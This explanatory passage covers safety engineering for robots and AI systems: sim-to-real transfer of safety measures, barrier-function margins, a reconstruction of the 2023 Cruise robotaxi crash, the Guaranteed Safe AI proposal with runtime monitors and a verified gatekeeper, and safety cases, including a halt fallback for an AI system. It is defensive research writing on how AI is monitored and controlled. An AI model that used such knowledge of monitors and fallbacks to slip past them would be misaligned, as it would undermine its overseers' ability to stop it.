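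Simulated and real task success had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. For runs that were both successful and safe, the correlation was 0.88, and the simulator ranked the three policies correctly under all four conditions. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was only 0.09, so the simulator gave no useful indication of how often accidents would happen. It did reproduce the kinds of accident. One policy, for example, opened the drawer only after knocking the object over, both in simulation and on the real arm.

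The correlation of 0.09 may exaggerate the gap between simulation and reality. With 30 runs, the estimate of a true 20% violation rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and this noise lowers any correlation. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only roughly, and an operator judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. However, the same problems affected the other two measures, which agreed well between simulation and reality.

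*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested its policy in 500 real trials on a wheeled Jackal robot. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The policy was cautious by design, and the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the main differences were sensor noise and delays. A cautious policy can stay safe despite such differences by failing to reach its goal. Task success and safety can therefore transfer independently from simulation to a real robot, so a designer has to measure both on the real machine.

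Real robots can also violate a barrier condition without crashing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path. The robot avoided them every time, but its barrier function dipped slightly below zero as they passed, which a proof for the ideal model would rule out. Possible causes include wheels that slip in turns, late and noisy estimates of the pedestrians' positions, and commands that stay fixed between updates. The robot stayed clear because its designers had trained the filter with robot and pedestrian radii 5 cm larger than the real ones. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports the same pattern on another ground robot, where a small buffer zone prevented collisions.

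A margin like this is a practical way to handle model error, and researchers can test it in a simulator by changing one thing at a time. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduced the friction of a simulated floor by 15% and 30% without updating the models used by the robot's planner and safety filter. Across 16 obstacle layouts, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 at the 15% reduction and 7 at the 30% reduction. With the filter, it was unsafe on none at 15% and 1 at 30%. The filter's model was also wrong, but the filter still had some room for error. With only 16 layouts, the difference at the 30% reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

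All of these margins protect against errors of roughly the expected size. The 5 cm margin would not help if the robot failed to detect a pedestrian. Recovery has its own margins, which ordinary tests may not reveal. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that, after the move to hardware, a robot can keep avoiding collisions while losing its room to recover, or keep completing tasks while its safety interventions come too late.

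### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a **minimal risk condition**, which is the engineering term for being stopped in a safer place. The manoeuvre was a recovery mechanism, and it caused much of the harm.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

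| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the taxi down |
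| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The taxi waited a twentieth of a second after stopping before it began to pull over, so a test that measured only the recovery delay would have given it an excellent score. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving.

The software first failed to detect what had happened. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), it chose between pulling over and staying put based on features of the collision, such as where on the car it occurred. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. A camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as a person's. The technical investigation found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, so the system might well have passed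 a test of whether each component met its specification.

With the pedestrian under the car, any path to the roadside would drag her, so the taxi was not in a recoverable state if its backup policy was to pull over. But its model of the world did not include her, so any check based on that model could have approved the manoeuvre. The wheels spinning against her body were evidence that the model was wrong. This wheel spin eventually caused the taxi to stop, when it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

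Staying put isn't always right either. Cruise's stranded taxis had blocked traffic and emergency vehicles before, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly. He recommends that after a collision, a taxi wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a taxi would stay still in this situation.

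Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled an unconscious student pilot's F-16 out of a dive. The rescue proves that such a recovery can succeed outside a simulator. However, the system's choice was in one respect easier than the choice after a collision on a city street, where the safe direction depends on where people are. A diving aircraft with enough height left can escape the danger by rolling level and climbing, and there is rarely anything else in the way. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the dives in which the system acted too late or not at all, and any cases in which it took control unnecessarily.

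### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from carts and aircraft to powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, and a **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Getting from there to a safe deployed system takes four premises:

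1. People can build a world model that covers the ways in which the AI could cause serious harm.
2. They can specify that harm mathematically.
3. A verifier can prove that the AI keeps the risk of it below a chosen limit in the world model.
4. Developers deploy only systems that have such a proof.

The first premise faces every problem described above, on a larger scale. If engineers can be wrong about a car's friction or a robot's delay, a model of how an AI's advice affects a city could be wrong in many more ways. The usual reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it accounts for the uncertainty. A proof that covers all levels of friction from a dry floor to a wet one still holds when the floor is wet. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's director, Ammann, wants models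 that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). But allowing for more uncertainty rules out more actions, and a model that allowed for almost anything would rule out nearly all of them. A cart whose brakes might slow it at anywhere from 0.5 to 2 m/s² must stay at least 16 m from the wall when moving at 4 m/s.

Ammann also proposes monitors that check at run time whether observations still fit the model. These help only if they detect the error while the agent can still recover from it. If a monitor first detects a cart's weak brakes when the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the cart can't stop in time. If the cart tests its brakes for 0.2 seconds at a distance of 10 m, it slows by 0.3 m/s instead of the expected 0.4, and it still has plenty of room to stop. Many harmful effects of an AI system can't be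 tested safely in advance like this.

The second premise is hard because people often learn what they should have prohibited only after something has gone wrong. Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them. Among other specifications, the programme considers one that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It would have been useful to check the Cruise taxi's plan against such a limit before it pulled over, but the result would have been wrong unless the world model had included the person underneath.

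AI progress has made the third premise more plausible. Finding a proof for a large system used to take far too much human work. Checking a proof is comparatively easy, so an untrusted AI can search for proofs and a small trusted program can check them. Ammann points to the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Software suits proofs unusually well because the verified code is very close to what runs. A helicopter's surroundings are not available as code, so seL4's success supports the third premise much more than the first.

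The fourth premise is political and commercial rather than mathematical. The original ARIA programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme focuses instead on making society more resilient. Because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, ARIA also cancelled a plan to train its own models and moved the £18 million budget to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

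As of May 2026, the tooling work was fully funded, some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) says this is partly because the programme needs to have an effect sooner and information technology provides feedback much faster than other fields. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the gap between model and reality is small there, but success would not show how well the approach works for physical or social systems. For machines, the programme's plans include a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about all three together. This is essentially the Simplex architecture from 1998, with AI helping to write the proof.

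### Safety cases

Neither a proof nor a test is enough alone, so engineers in several industries combine them in a **safety case**, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The argument has to cover the possibility that the model is wrong. Different kinds of evidence can support different parts of the argument.

Suppose a warehouse wants fewer than one crash in 100,000 runs of the cart. The safety case could have four parts:

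- **Proof.** If the brakes, sensors and delays stay within stated limits, the filtered cart never hits the wall.
- **Tests on the real floor.** In 2,995 runs, instruments found everything within those limits, so with 95% confidence the limits fail in fewer than one run in 1,000.
- **Monitoring.** Engineers deliberately created 299 faults, such as worn brakes, and the monitor caught each one in time. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1%.
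- **Fallback.** When the monitor raises an alarm, the cart stops while it still has room and waits for a person.

The cart can then hit the wall only if a limit fails and the monitor misses it, which happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs (1/1,000 × 1/100). Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence. Testing alone would take about 300,000 clean runs to reach the same target, so the combination needs nearly 99% fewer runs.

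The multiplication assumes that the 299 artificial faults resemble the real ones. If the usual real fault is locked wheels on a wet floor, and the monitor measures speed from the wheels, it may miss nearly every case, which puts the bound back at one in 1,000. The fallback can also cause harm. If false alarms stop the cart once in 50 runs, and a forklift hits a stopped cart once in 10,000 stops, this adds two crashes per million runs. A safety case for the Cruise taxi would have needed a similar calculation of the risk from pulling over.

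Evidence from a simulator can be part of a safety case if the case also contains evidence about the gap between the simulator and reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) analyses a test that a policy from a simulator must pass before it replaces the one in use. The test may need more data if the possible gap is larger or the policy's margin in simulation is smaller. Collecting more data is not enough to get a policy approved if it is unsafe in reality. In experiments on three tasks, this method stayed within its safety limit and achieved more reward than the other safe methods. Constrained Policy Optimization, which kept learning in the target environment, achieved the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

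A safety case also has to change when an accident contradicts it, so its reviewers need to learn what happened. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator found that before the company met officials on October 3, 2023, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video for the officials, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it properly, and nobody from the company pointed out the dragging in those meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

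Developers could also write a safety case for an AI system with no brakes or walls to model. Suppose a company tests a new system without internet access and, as a fallback, can stop its output within 30 seconds of an order to halt. The 30 seconds don't include the time someone needs to notice a problem and give the order. Whether 30 seconds is short enough depends on what the system could do in the meantime, just as the cart's longest safe delay depends on its speed and its distance from the wall.
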